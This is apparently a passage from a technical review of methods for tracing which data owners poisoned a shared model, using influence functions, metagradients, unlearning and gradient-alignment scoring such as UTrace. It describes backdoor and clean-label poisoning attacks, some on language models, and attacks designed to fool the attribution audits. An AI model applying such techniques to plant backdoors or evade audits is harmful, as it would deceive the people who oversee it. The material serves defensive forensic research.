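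Basu, Pope and Feizi tested the method in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021). According to *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), they found that the method's accuracy varied with the network's depth and width and with regularisation, and that its estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining.

Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that damped influence functions approximate what they called the proximal Bregman response, rather than the result of retraining. To compute this response, one starts from the finished model and reduces the weight of the chosen data, while penalizing changes to the model's outputs on the training data and to its parameters. Tan and colleagues list the reasons Bae and colleagues gave for the mismatch with retraining: retraining starts from scratch while the estimate starts from the finished model, damping acts as an extra penalty,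 and the original training hadn't converged.

This explanation makes influence functions easier to understand, but it doesn't solve the hospitals' problem. An auditor who wants to know whether the error would have happened without hospital 7's data needs the result of retraining without it. Influence functions may still be useful for choosing which hospitals to test first.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measured their estimates against the proximal Bregman response. They point out that a hospital's summed score may be near zero either because none of its examples matters or because large effects in opposite directions cancel. Their method divides the hospital's examples into two clusters and reweights each cluster's estimated parameter shift, using the curvature that would disappear with the data. This is a Newton step restricted to two directions in parameter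 space, so it avoids inverting a new Hessian.

They scored the estimates by $R^2$, which compares the predicted sizes with the true ones and is 1 for a perfect match. Rescaling the group's whole estimated shift by a single factor improved on the standard formula. Using two clusters raised the median $R^2$ further, from 0.891 to 0.945 with 30% of the data removed from the dog-and-fish task, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9 with 1% removed. These figures are much better than the fragility debate would suggest, but they come from random groups and don't measure agreement with retraining.

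Poisoning tests are closer to what an auditor needs. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) started from a single misclassified image and tried to find the poisoned training images that caused the error. EK-FAC, a standard approximation of the influence function for large networks, found only a few of the poisoned images and also flagged many clean ones.

Their own method measures how influence changes when they alter the misclassified image. They give it a random label, blur it or rotate it, then recalculate the influence of every training image. Poisoned images consistently lose influence because the alteration breaks their link to the error, while clean images show no clear pattern. The method flags an image if its influence drops sharply under nearly all the alterations. In tests with three attacks, including a clean-label one, removing the flagged images and then repairing the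 model worked better with this method than with the other detection methods. In one test, only 125 of 50,000 training images were poisoned. The hospitals' auditor could count the flagged scans from each hospital, although an honest hospital with unusual scans might also have some flagged.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum. They treat training as a long chain of calculations and differentiate through all of it. Let $s_t$ be the state of training after step $t$, including the model's parameters, and let $w_z$ be the weight of example $z$. The chain rule gives

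$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_z} = \sum_{t} \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_z}.$$

The first factor is the effect of one training step's result on the final error, through all the later steps. The second is the effect of the example's weight on that training step, with the state before the step held fixed. The calculation starts at the end of training and works backwards. Adding up the results for a hospital's examples and reversing the sign gives the hospital's estimated influence.

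Working backwards requires the state at every step. *GUILD* (2026), which uses the method to choose training data for systems that learn by imitation, notes that a naive version would save the model after each step. For ResNet-18, 10,000 saved copies would take about 450 gigabytes. The REPLAY algorithm instead recalculates most of the states when it needs them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied this approach to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

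Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retraining ResNet-9 without them. The correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

Part of the improvement comes from removing seed noise. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so they predict how one particular model would have turned out. That suits an audit, since the incident involved one model, but estimating the average effect across seeds would take a separate calculation for each seed.

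The method still assumes that the effect of a small change in the data's weight continues at the same rate until the data is fully removed. If training converges, it gives −0.67 for the mean of 30 numbers, the same as the ordinary influence function, and it misses most of the backdoor in the trigger example. A correlation of 0.96 for random 1% removals is therefore weak evidence of the method's accuracy for a hospital that holds 10% of the data or all of the poison.

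Training also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Engineers can often find a smooth alternative, but they have to do so before training the model.

One backward pass scores every hospital and takes roughly as much computation as one training run, or $C$, compared with $9C$ for retraining. Each new incident needs another pass, whereas the auditor can reuse the retrained models. After about nine incidents, the two approaches have used the same amount of computation, and retraining is exact.

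Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the work when there are many incidents in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can measure influence on any weighted sum of the incidents' losses. They choose a few informative sums and use the results to estimate the scores for each incident. An auditor with twenty misread scans that all show the same white square may not need separate scores, because one pass on the scans' total loss would show which hospitals influenced the whole set.

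### What an auditor would need in federated learning and MPC

Calculating an influence function requires the finished model, the gradients on every hospital's data and the curvature of the loss. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the Hessian $H$, the matrix that describes this curvature, would have more than 100 trillion entries. Standard solvers can find $q = H^{-1}\nabla f$ without writing $H$ out, because they use only products of $H$ with a vector.

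In federated learning, each hospital can calculate these products on its own scans, and the server can average them. Once the server has $q$, it sends $q$ to every hospital. Each hospital multiplies $q$ by its total gradient, divides by $N$ and returns the resulting number as its score. For a Newton step, the server solves again for each hospital, leaving that hospital's products out of the average.

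This requires no retraining, but all ten hospitals must still have their scans and use them honestly. A guilty hospital could calculate its score from clean scans or report zero. A consortium could reduce this problem by storing every hospital's total gradient when training ends, which takes about 45 megabytes per hospital for ResNet-18. The stored gradients would also help if a hospital later left, although the auditor would still need a stored estimate of the curvature.

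In MPC the servers can do the whole calculation on shares, and commitments to the original data can stop a hospital from swapping its scans. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. A solver that takes 50 steps, each using the full dataset, goes through the scans 50 times, compared with 30 for the ResNet-18 training run described earlier, and it has to start again for each incident. Using a sample of the scans would make it faster but less accurate.

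Fan and colleagues suggest calculating influence only for the network's last layer. In ResNet-18, this layer has about 5,000 parameters when there are ten labels, so its Hessian is small enough to invert. They justify this by assuming that the earlier layers would hardly change without the removed data. This assumption is doubtful for a backdoor, since those layers may have learned to detect the trigger from the poisoned data.

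When Fan and colleagues can't read the rest of the training data, they use only the curvature of the data they want to remove. This is enough for them to decide which of those examples to unlearn most strongly. An auditor who did the same would use a different Hessian for each hospital, so the scores would not be comparable.

Differentiating through training needs the most information: the exact order of the data, the random seed, and either the saved states or a way to recalculate them. In federated learning, every hospital would have to work backwards through its own part of each round, so the auditor would need as much cooperation as for another full training run. In MPC, the servers could do the calculation without the hospitals once they had the data again. This would take roughly as long as one ResNet-18 training run, estimated earlier at 17 to 29 days.

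## Unlearning one owner at a time instead of retraining

Approximate unlearning replaces each retraining with a short extra training run on the finished model. To test hospital 7, the auditor trains the model so that its predictions become uncertain on hospital 7's scans but stay correct on the other hospitals' scans. The auditor then gives the altered model the misread tumour scan. If the model is much less confident in its wrong answer, hospital 7 becomes a suspect. The auditor goes back to the original model and does the same for the next hospital. Unlike an influence function, this method needs no Hessian, because the auditor changes the model and looks at the result.

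### How the extra training works

To make the model unsure, the auditor replaces the label of each of the hospital's scans with an uninformative one, $u$, which gives every possible label the same probability. With two labels, that is half "tumour" and half "clear". Starting from the finished model's parameters, the auditor then trains to reduce

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i}\ell(\theta;x,u)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_i}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

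The first sum is lowest when the model's predictions are as uncertain as possible for every scan from hospital $i$. The second sum encourages the model to keep predicting the original labels for the other hospitals' scans. Without it, training could lower the first sum by making the model's predictions uncertain for all scans.

The score is the rise in the loss on the wrong answer. This loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is now the probability of "clear". A large rise means the model has become much less likely to give the wrong answer.

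The auditor still needs every hospital's data, because of the second sum, but far less computation than exact retraining.

### From clusters of examples to whole owners

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used unlearning to find poisoned examples in a dataset that the auditor can read. Shan and colleagues had first tried influence functions on a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor, but both precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that get flagged) stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. They blamed the poor accuracy on scoring examples one at a time, since a poisoning attack needs many examples and each contributes little.

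Their system therefore tests groups. For each example, it calculates the gradient that would make the last layer's output for that example uncertain, and it sorts the examples into two clusters with similar gradients. It then unlearns one cluster and checks whether the loss on the incident's wrong answer rises. If it doesn't, the system treats the cluster as not responsible and sets it aside. It splits the remaining examples again and continues until it can't set any more aside, then flags those left as responsible for the attack.

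For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, the two kinds of cluster gave very different results. The probabilities here are calculated from the average losses.

| Model | Loss on the wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| After unlearning an innocent cluster | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| After unlearning a poisoned cluster | 6.91 | 0.001 |

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on images and malware, with 1,000 incidents for each combination of attack and dataset. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Tracing the CIFAR-10 backdoor took 11 minutes, and the slowest case, on 2.6 million face photographs, took three and a half hours. Clean-label poison was harder to separate from unpoisoned data. One such attack on CIFAR-10 took about 11 rounds of splitting, compared with three for the simple backdoor.

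One test used a face recognition model with a backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses. The poisoned photographs that the system missed were mostly harmless. Removing them and repeating the attack lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02%.

The system can also conclude that nobody poisoned the data. An ordinary mistake usually depends on many parts of the training set, so unlearning either cluster affects it. The system then can't rule out either cluster, and it stops without accusing anyone. It did this correctly for every ordinary mistake Shan and colleagues tested, and for every error they caused by altering the input to an unpoisoned model.

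The results are impressive, but the image backdoor tests poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than the stealthy attacks described earlier did. The method also requires an auditor who can read and sort every example.

Lycklama and colleagues brought unlearning into MPC with Camel, the system from *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*. Camel treats each owner's dataset as a group, so it doesn't need clustering. The servers unlearn each owner's data in advance, which takes weeks for a model like ResNet-18, and store the resulting models as secret shares. When someone reports an incident, the servers run the input through all of these models and compare the losses.

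Grouping data by owner weakens the signal. Shan and colleagues' clusters can combine the poison from hospitals A and B, since it affects the model in the same way, and unlearning that cluster disables the attack completely. Unlearning hospital A's dataset removes only A's share of the poison, along with thousands of honest scans.

### Why unlearning does not give the leave-one-out model

A model that had never seen hospital 4's scans would still read most of them correctly, because it would have learned from similar scans at the other nine hospitals. Unlearning instead trains the model to be uncertain about them, which conflicts with what it learned from the other hospitals' data.

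Suppose all ten hospitals contribute equal numbers of one kind of unmistakable tumour scan. A model retrained without hospital 4 still gives such scans a probability of "tumour" close to 1. If the auditor unlearns hospital 4, nine tenths of these scans keep the label "tumour" and one tenth become half and half. A model that fits this mixture gives

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95.$$

So unlearning an honest hospital's data makes the model slightly worse at its ordinary work. That hardly matters for an obvious tumour, but it could change the model's answer on a borderline scan and make the honest hospital look responsible for the attack.

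Unlearning also starts from a trained network, which may already have layers that detect the trigger, rather than from random parameters. A few passes at a low learning rate might change only how the last layers use information about the trigger. Rose and colleagues used five passes for each owner, at a hundredth of the original training's initial learning rate. More passes or a higher rate would give a different model and perhaps a different score. Leave-one-out doesn't require choosing these settings because it uses the original training procedure.

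### Why unlearning can expose shared poison

This difference can make unlearning work better than exact retraining when several hospitals hold the same poison. A model retrained without A can still learn the error from B's scans, as the theorem on shared poison showed. Unlearning keeps A's scans in the training set but gives them labels that conflict with B's. The model can't fit both sets of labels, so it becomes less certain about scans with the trigger.

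Rose and colleagues work out how much less certain for a model that matches the proportions of labels in its training data exactly. Suppose no honest scan carries the trigger. Let $q$ be the probability of the wrong label among the poisoned scans, $r$ the share of the poison that the auditor unlearns, and $C$ the number of labels. After unlearning, a share $r$ of the scans with the trigger have the uninformative label and the rest are unchanged, so the probability of the wrong answer is

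$$(1-r)\,q + \frac{r}{C} \;=\; q - r\left(q - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

In the hospital example, A holds half of the poison, there are two labels and $q$ is close to 1. Unlearning A lowers the probability of "clear" from 1 to 0.75. Unlearning an honest hospital leaves it at 1, because none of that hospital's scans carry the trigger.

The earlier model of a trigger, in which a penalty limits how firmly training learns the backdoor, shows what happens under less ideal conditions. The table gives the probability of "clear" for a tumour scan with the trigger, assuming the auditor runs the unlearning until it converges.

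| Penalty $\lambda$ | Original model | Retrained without A | After unlearning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With a penalty of 1, retraining without A changes the probability by 0.02, which seed noise could easily hide. Unlearning A changes it by 0.24. The model still predicts "clear" in both cases, so an auditor who looked only at the label would miss the effect.

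Experiments support this explanation. Rose and colleagues spread 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images over up to four of ten owners, and unlearning ranked every guilty owner above every innocent one. With four guilty owners, removing one owner's data would have left about 1,900 poisoned images in the training set. In Goel and colleagues' experiment with a similar attack, 150 poisoned images were enough to restore the backdoor, so exact retraining without each owner in turn would probably have failed to identify any of the four.

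Retraining gives the clearer answer in this model when there is a single culprit. If A held all 300 poisoned scans and the penalty were 1, retraining without A would lower the probability of "clear" to 0.05, but unlearning A would lower it only to 0.49.

Real networks can do better than the formula implies. With ten labels, the formula puts the probability of the wrong answer at 0.10 or higher, but in Shan and colleagues' test it fell to about 0.001. The formula treats images with the trigger as a separate group. However, once the trigger loses its effect, a network can use the rest of the image, which it still learns to label correctly from the remaining data. The formula is therefore more useful for finding the method's weak points than for predicting exact scores.

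### When the signal disappears

Unlearning a guilty owner lowers the probability of the wrong answer by $r(q-1/C)$. This drop is small if $r$ is small or $q$ is close to $1/C$.

A small $r$ means the owner held only a small part of the poison. If four hospitals hold equal amounts of the poison and there are two labels, unlearning one hospital's data lowers the probability of "clear" from about 1 to 0.87. With twenty such owners, it falls only to 0.97.

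Scoring by the loss helps here because it magnifies small changes near certainty. If the original probability is 0.999, unlearning one of the twenty lowers it by only 0.025 but multiplies the loss by 26, from 0.001 to 0.026. However, the loss also magnifies harmless changes. If unlearning an honest hospital moves the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the loss rises tenfold, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

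The product is also small if the model gave the wrong answer a low probability before unlearning. An attacker only needs the wrong label to be more probable than any other, so with ten labels a probability of 0.2 could be enough. Even if the auditor then unlearned all the poison, the probability would fall only to 0.1 under the formula, and the loss would rise by 0.69. If the original probability had been close to 1, the loss would have risen by 2.3.

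Rose and colleagues designed attacks to exploit the method's weaknesses. One makes the model's wrong answers less confident. Another makes the attack's success depend on the model's general accuracy, so unlearning an honest owner also disrupts the attack and makes that owner look guilty. A third combines the two.

They scored the resulting rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when every guilty owner ranks above every innocent one. With a single guilty owner, each trial scores 1 divided by that owner's position, so second place scores 0.5. A random order of ten owners would average

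$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{10}\right)\approx 0.29.$$

The table shows the combined attack on CIFAR-10. The last column shows Rose and colleagues' own method, which scores an owner by gradient alignment, meaning how closely the training steps caused by that owner's data align with the direction of the error.

| Guilty owners out of ten | Unlearning | Random order (calculated) | Gradient alignment |
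|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Unlearning did hardly better than chance. Its score rises down the column only because a random guess is more likely to be right when there are more guilty owners. Gradient alignment stayed above 0.99 throughout.

Low confidence caused most of the drop in unlearning's score. On its own, it cut the score to 0.65 with one guilty owner and 0.48 with two. The attack tied to general accuracy lowered it only to 0.97 with one guilty owner and 0.92 with four. The combined attack also did much less harm on the clothing pictures, where unlearning still scored 0.99 with one guilty owner and 0.87 with four. Unlearning does have this weakness, but its size depends heavily on the data and the model.

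Shan and colleagues also tested countermeasures, and their system kept precision and recall above 90% wherever the attack still worked. But their attackers mostly tried to confuse the clustering, such as by making poisoned examples resemble honest ones or by splitting them into two groups. None tried to make the wrong answer less confident, so these tests provide little evidence of how Camel would cope with such an attack.

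### Tracing datasets in language models

Isonuma and Titov's method, UnTrac, unlearns whole text collections. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on each piece of text. UnTrac uses gradient ascent, which adjusts them in the opposite direction, so the model gets worse at predicting one collection. If the model also becomes much less likely to produce toxic text, for instance, that collection probably contributed to that behavior. UnTrac has no second sum to protect the other collections, so the auditor doesn't need their data, but nothing stops the model from getting worse at everything.

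Gradient ascent might simply damage the model's ability to give a certain kind of answer. Isonuma and Titov checked this with a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on four small sets of questions. The test task was to give the number that comes after a given one. Two of the training sets had much the same task, and the other two had questions about the length of a word. In each pair, one set had answers in digits, like the test task, and the other had answers in words.

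Retraining without each set showed that the topic mattered more than the format. UnTrac likewise gave both similar sets more influence than both dissimilar ones. A simpler method, which multiplies gradients from the finished model, gave the dissimilar set with answers in digits almost as much influence as the similar set with answers in digits. Isonuma and Titov also applied UnTrac to the eight text collections mentioned earlier, using tests for toxic language, biased text and false answers. Its estimates matched the retraining results much better than those from influence functions did.

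UnTrac needs a separate run for each collection, which is expensive when there are hundreds. A second version, UnTrac-Inv, needs only one. It unlearns the test examples and measures how much the loss rises on each training collection. To see why this can work, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on collection $i$ and $g_*$ the gradient of the loss on the incident. One small step of ascent on the collection moves the parameters by $\eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and changes the incident's loss by about

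$$\eta\, g_*^{\top} g_i.$$

One step of ascent on the incident changes the collection's loss by the same amount, because the order of the two gradients doesn't affect their product. The two versions diverge as the number of steps grows, so Isonuma and Titov ran UnTrac-Inv for only five steps. They found it more sensitive than UnTrac to step size and step count.

For each incident, UnTrac-Inv would need one short unlearning run and a pass through each of the ten hospitals' scans. That is attractive in MPC, where Camel has to prepare ten models. But Isonuma and Titov tested it on ordinary text collections, not deliberately poisoned data, and used many test examples instead of one misread scan.

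Gradient ascent could also be slow to start on a backdoor. If the model labels a poisoned scan "clear" with a probability of 0.999, the gradient is very small, so plain ascent hardly moves the parameters at first. Training the model towards an uninformative label gives a large gradient immediately, because the model is so confident in its original answer. Isonuma and Titov found that UnTrac works reliably with optimisers that rescale each step, such as Adam. Such optimisers would reduce the problem.

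### Does unlearning remove the influence?

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested several practical methods for approximate unlearning on image classifiers and language models. The methods left much of the poison's effect in place for several types of poisoning, including targeted attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget.

This is a serious problem if the consortium wants to repair its model, but less serious if it wants to find the culprit. Suppose unlearning A lowers the probability of "clear" from 0.999 to 0.75, while unlearning any honest hospital leaves it above 0.99. The model still misreads the scan, so the repair has failed, but ranking the hospitals by the drop in probability correctly puts A first. The auditor therefore shouldn't rule out a hospital just because the model still makes the error after unlearning its data.

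In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) measure how much a model still reveals about data it has supposedly unlearned. They take a set of training batches, pick half at random, and train a model on that half and the data outside the set. They then unlearn the chosen half. An auditor who knows the starting parameters and the order of training, but sees the model only after unlearning, guesses which batches were chosen. If unlearning worked perfectly, the auditor could do no better than chance.

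They convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which has the same meaning as in differential privacy. Here it limits how far the unlearned model can differ from one trained without the data. With ten batches, there are 252 ways to choose five. For a given $\varepsilon$, the auditor's chance of naming all five correctly is at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+251}.$$

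The exponent is $2\varepsilon$ because two unlearned models can each differ from the reference model by $\varepsilon$, in opposite directions. An auditor who could name the right five 95% of the time would show that $\varepsilon$ is at least 4.2. With more batches, an auditor can reveal larger values of $\varepsilon$.

In tests on CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare's text, unlearning methods without a proven guarantee often had lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ above 50 or 60. These methods included gradient ascent, further training on only the remaining data, and alternating between raising the loss on the unwanted data and lowering it on the rest. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is effectively no guarantee. Two methods with proven guarantees had very small lower bounds, consistent with those guarantees.

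A large bound can mean that the old influence remains, but the auditor could also recognise unlearned data because the model has become unusually bad at it. Camel's uninformative labels make this more likely. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did not test Camel's version of unlearning, but their results are a good reason not to treat its models as substitutes for retrained ones.

An unlearning method with a proven guarantee produces a model that behaves like one trained without the owner's data. An audit using this method would still miss poison shared by several owners, just as exact retraining does, so the guarantee would not necessarily make the audit better.

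## Scoring owners by how their data pulled the model towards the error

Leave-one-out tests whether the error would have happened without hospital 7's data, while gradient alignment measures whether that data pushed the model towards the error during the actual training run. The auditor can compute gradient alignment from a record of that run, without training another model. If hospitals A and B hold the same poison, both get a high score because the data from each pushed the model towards the error, even if the attack would have worked with only one of them.

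### Measuring the push from one scan

As in UnTrac-Inv, the effect of one small step on the incident is a product of two gradients. Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$ at step $t$, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. Let $\hat z$ be the misread tumour scan together with the wrong label, "clear". A step on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t g_t(z)$, so it changes the loss on $\hat z$ by about

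$$-\eta_t\, g_t(z)^{\top} g_t(\hat z).$$

If the product of the two gradients is positive, training on $z$ lowered the loss on the wrong answer and so made the model more likely to call the tumour scan "clear".

Adding up these changes over the whole run would mean keeping a copy of the model from every step. TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues developed for explaining a model's outputs, uses a small set $\mathcal{T}$ of saved copies, called checkpoints. Rose and colleagues describe its score as a weighted sum of gradient products:

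$$\text{TracIn}(z,\hat z) = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \eta_t\, g_t(z)^{\top} g_t(\hat z).$$

There is no Hessian to invert here, because the formula doesn't try to predict where training would have ended without $z$.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the misread scan's gradient at one checkpoint is (3, 4). With a learning rate of 0.01, three training scans might score as follows:

| Training scan | Gradient | TracIn score | Cosine |
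|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, labelled "clear" | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| Honest and hard to read, labelled "clear" | (10, 0) | 0.300 | 0.6 |
| Honest, labelled "tumour" | (−4, 0) | −0.120 | −0.6 |

The hard honest scan gets 12 times the poisoned scan's TracIn score, although its gradient points less directly towards the error. Its gradient is large because the model still gets the scan wrong. The model has already learned the poisoned scan, so that scan's gradient is now small.

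The last column shows the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Hammoudeh and colleagues put this in place of the plain product in a score called GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

$$\text{GAS}(z,\hat z) = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \eta_t\, \frac{g_t(z)^{\top} g_t(\hat z)}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(\hat z)\rVert}.$$

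The poisoned scan now ranks first. But GAS does not estimate how far a scan moved the model, since a scan with a tiny gradient can still get the highest possible score.

### Why other owners' copies don't lower the score

A scan's score at a given checkpoint depends only on that checkpoint, the scan and the incident. If hospital B holds a copy of hospital A's poisoned scan, B's copy gets the same score as A's, and A's score doesn't change. In the earlier example, where 100 poisoned scans were enough and A and B held 150 each, leave-one-out gave both hospitals 0 and the Shapley value gave each 1/2. Gradient alignment gives both the full score, and would do the same for ten hospitals with the same poisoned scans.

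The checkpoints do depend on how much poison there was. In the earlier model of a trigger, with a penalty of 1, a poisoned scan's gradient at the end of training has size 0.041 if only A holds poison and 0.023 if B also holds the same amount, because the model has learned the backdoor more firmly. The incident's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so TracIn's product falls to less than a third of its value. The cosine stays at 1, since the two gradients still point the same way, and with only one parameter they could otherwise only be opposite. In a real network the cosine could change too, but there is no obvious reason for more copies of the poison to turn its gradient away from the incident's.

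### How UTrace scores an owner

UTrace, the system that Rose and colleagues built for MPC, turns scores for single examples into scores for owners. With their settings for CIFAR-10, it works like this:

1. At 50 points during training, the servers save the model and the learning rate.
2. At each of these points, they calculate the gradient of every training image, for the network's last layer only.
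3. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to 64 numbers, and store the result.
4. When someone reports an incident, they calculate its gradient at each saved model, shrink it with the same matrices and work out a GAS score for every training image.
5. They average each owner's 32 highest scores and rank the owners by the result.

The servers do all of this on secret shares and reveal only the ranking. The owners don't have to come back for the audit, so a hospital that has left the consortium or deleted its scans can still get a score.

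Steps 2 and 3 make the storage manageable. Full ResNet-18 gradients for 50,000 images at 50 checkpoints would take about 110 terabytes at four bytes per number. The last layer's gradients take about 51 gigabytes, and shrinking them reduces this to 0.64 gigabytes. Each MPC server would need at least 0.64 gigabytes for its share.

Using only the last layer also makes it clearer what the score measures. If $p$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to an image, $y$ is the label written as a list of 0s with a single 1, and $\phi$ is the list of features that the earlier layers pass to the last one, then the gradient for the last layer's weights is $(p-y)\phi^{\top}$. The cosine for two images therefore splits into two factors:

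$$\cos\bigl(g(z),g(\hat z)\bigr) = \cos\bigl(p-y,\ \hat p-\hat y\bigr)\times\cos\bigl(\phi,\hat\phi\bigr).$$

With two labels, the first factor is 1 if the images have the same label and −1 if they don't. UTrace therefore gives the highest scores to training scans that have the wrong answer's label, "clear", and that the network represented as most similar to the misread scan during training. A poisoned scan with a bright square in the corner should score high, but an unpoisoned "clear" scan that happens to look like the tumour might too.

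The random matrix works because it preserves gradient products on average. Each entry of the matrix $G$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of values kept, and this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Gu)^{\top}(Gv)\bigr] = u^{\top}v$$

for any two fixed vectors $u$ and $v$. One draw can be some way off. For two unit vectors at right angles, the typical error is $1/\sqrt{r}$, or 0.125 with 64 numbers. Pruthi and colleagues reused one matrix for every checkpoint, so an unlucky draw could distort them all in the same way. Rose and colleagues draw a new matrix each time, which lets the errors partly cancel. Over 16 equally weighted checkpoints, the typical error of the average would be about 0.03.

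### How many of an owner's examples to count

Averaging all of an owner's scores would hide a small amount of poison. Suppose each hospital has 5,000 scans, honest scans score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one hospital also has five poisoned scans that score 0.9 each. If the honest scores follow a bell curve, the two kinds of hospital get roughly these averages:

| Highest scores counted | Honest hospital | Hospital with five poisoned scans |
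|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.144 |
| All 5,000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

When all the scans are counted, the difference between the two is smaller than the variation of about 0.0014 expected by chance between honest hospitals. Rose and colleagues also considered taking one gradient for the hospital's whole dataset, but this has the same weakness.

If the auditor counts very few scores, though, one odd scan could put an honest hospital at the top. Rose and colleagues found that results on CIFAR-10 got worse with fewer than 16 scores and, for a simple backdoor, with more than 32. With four guilty owners, UTrace detected nearly 100% of them using 32 scores but under 40% using 64. Probably only a few of each guilty owner's poisoned images lined up closely with the incident. Dilution by honest images is a less likely explanation, because each guilty owner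 held about 625 poisoned images. For an attack on a whole group of similar images, 256 scores worked best with four guilty owners. The auditor has to choose a number without knowing which attack took place, and 32 is a compromise.

An owner's size also affects its score. With the same bell curve, the 32 highest scores average about 0.22 for an honest hospital with 1,000 scans and 0.34 for one with 30,000, because the larger hospital has more chances of an unusual scan. Rose and colleagues barely tested for this problem, because they gave the ten owners almost identical mixtures of images. A consortium with one dominant hospital should compare each hospital with random samples of the same size.

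The average is also a poor measure of how much poison an owner held. In an earlier example, A held 250 poisoned scans, B held 50, and the attack needed 100. Leave-one-out cleared B. UTrace would probably give the two hospitals similar scores, because each has more than enough poisoned scans to fill its top 32. Similar scores help if the consortium wants to find everyone with poison, but they don't show whose poison made the attack possible.

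### Gradient scores against unlearning

Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with Camel's unlearning method, using ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and ten owners. Both methods flagged every owner whose score passed a threshold. Rose and colleagues set the threshold so that ordinary mistakes by unpoisoned models would get an innocent owner flagged 0.1% of the time. The simple backdoor used 2,500 poisoned images and the subpopulation attack used 1,000. Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack on a single test image, and Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, used 500 each.

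In the table, "found" is the share of guilty owners that the method accused, and "false" is the share of innocent ones.

| Attack | Guilty owners | Gradients: found | Gradients: false | Unlearning: found | Unlearning: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | 1 | 99.8% | 0.02% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Simple backdoor | 4 | 95.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Subpopulation | 1 | 72% | 0% | 92% | 0.1% |
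| Subpopulation | 4 | 24% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew | 1 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1 | 35% | 0.1% | 79% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4 | 0.2% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

For the simple backdoor with one guilty owner, unlearning falsely accuses each innocent owner 2.5% of the time. With nine innocent owners, that means about one false accusation in every four or five audits. A rate of 0.02% would mean one in more than 500 audits. Rose and colleagues attribute the false accusations to the loss, which magnifies harmless changes when the model is nearly certain of its answer.

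Unlearning did better than gradients against the subpopulation attack when one owner was guilty, but much worse when four were. Both methods ranked the four guilty owners well, with a mean average precision of 0.988 for gradients and 0.976 for unlearning, where 1 is perfect. So most of the gap between 24% and 1.6% comes from where the scores fell relative to the threshold. An auditor who looked at the top of either ranking would usually have found the right hospitals.

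The same pattern was clearer in tests on film reviews, where Rose and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a backdoor triggered by a biblical style of writing. With four guilty owners, the gradient method identified 85% of them and the unlearning method 5%, although both ranked every guilty owner above every innocent one. For an attack on a malware detector, the figures were 98% and 6%, and both rankings were again perfect.

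Neither method did well against the clean-label attacks. Gradients ranked owners better for Witches' Brew (0.91 against 0.84 with four guilty owners), and unlearning ranked them better for Sleeper Agent (0.98 against 0.90). Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing such attacks may require several incidents, or some knowledge of the type of attack.

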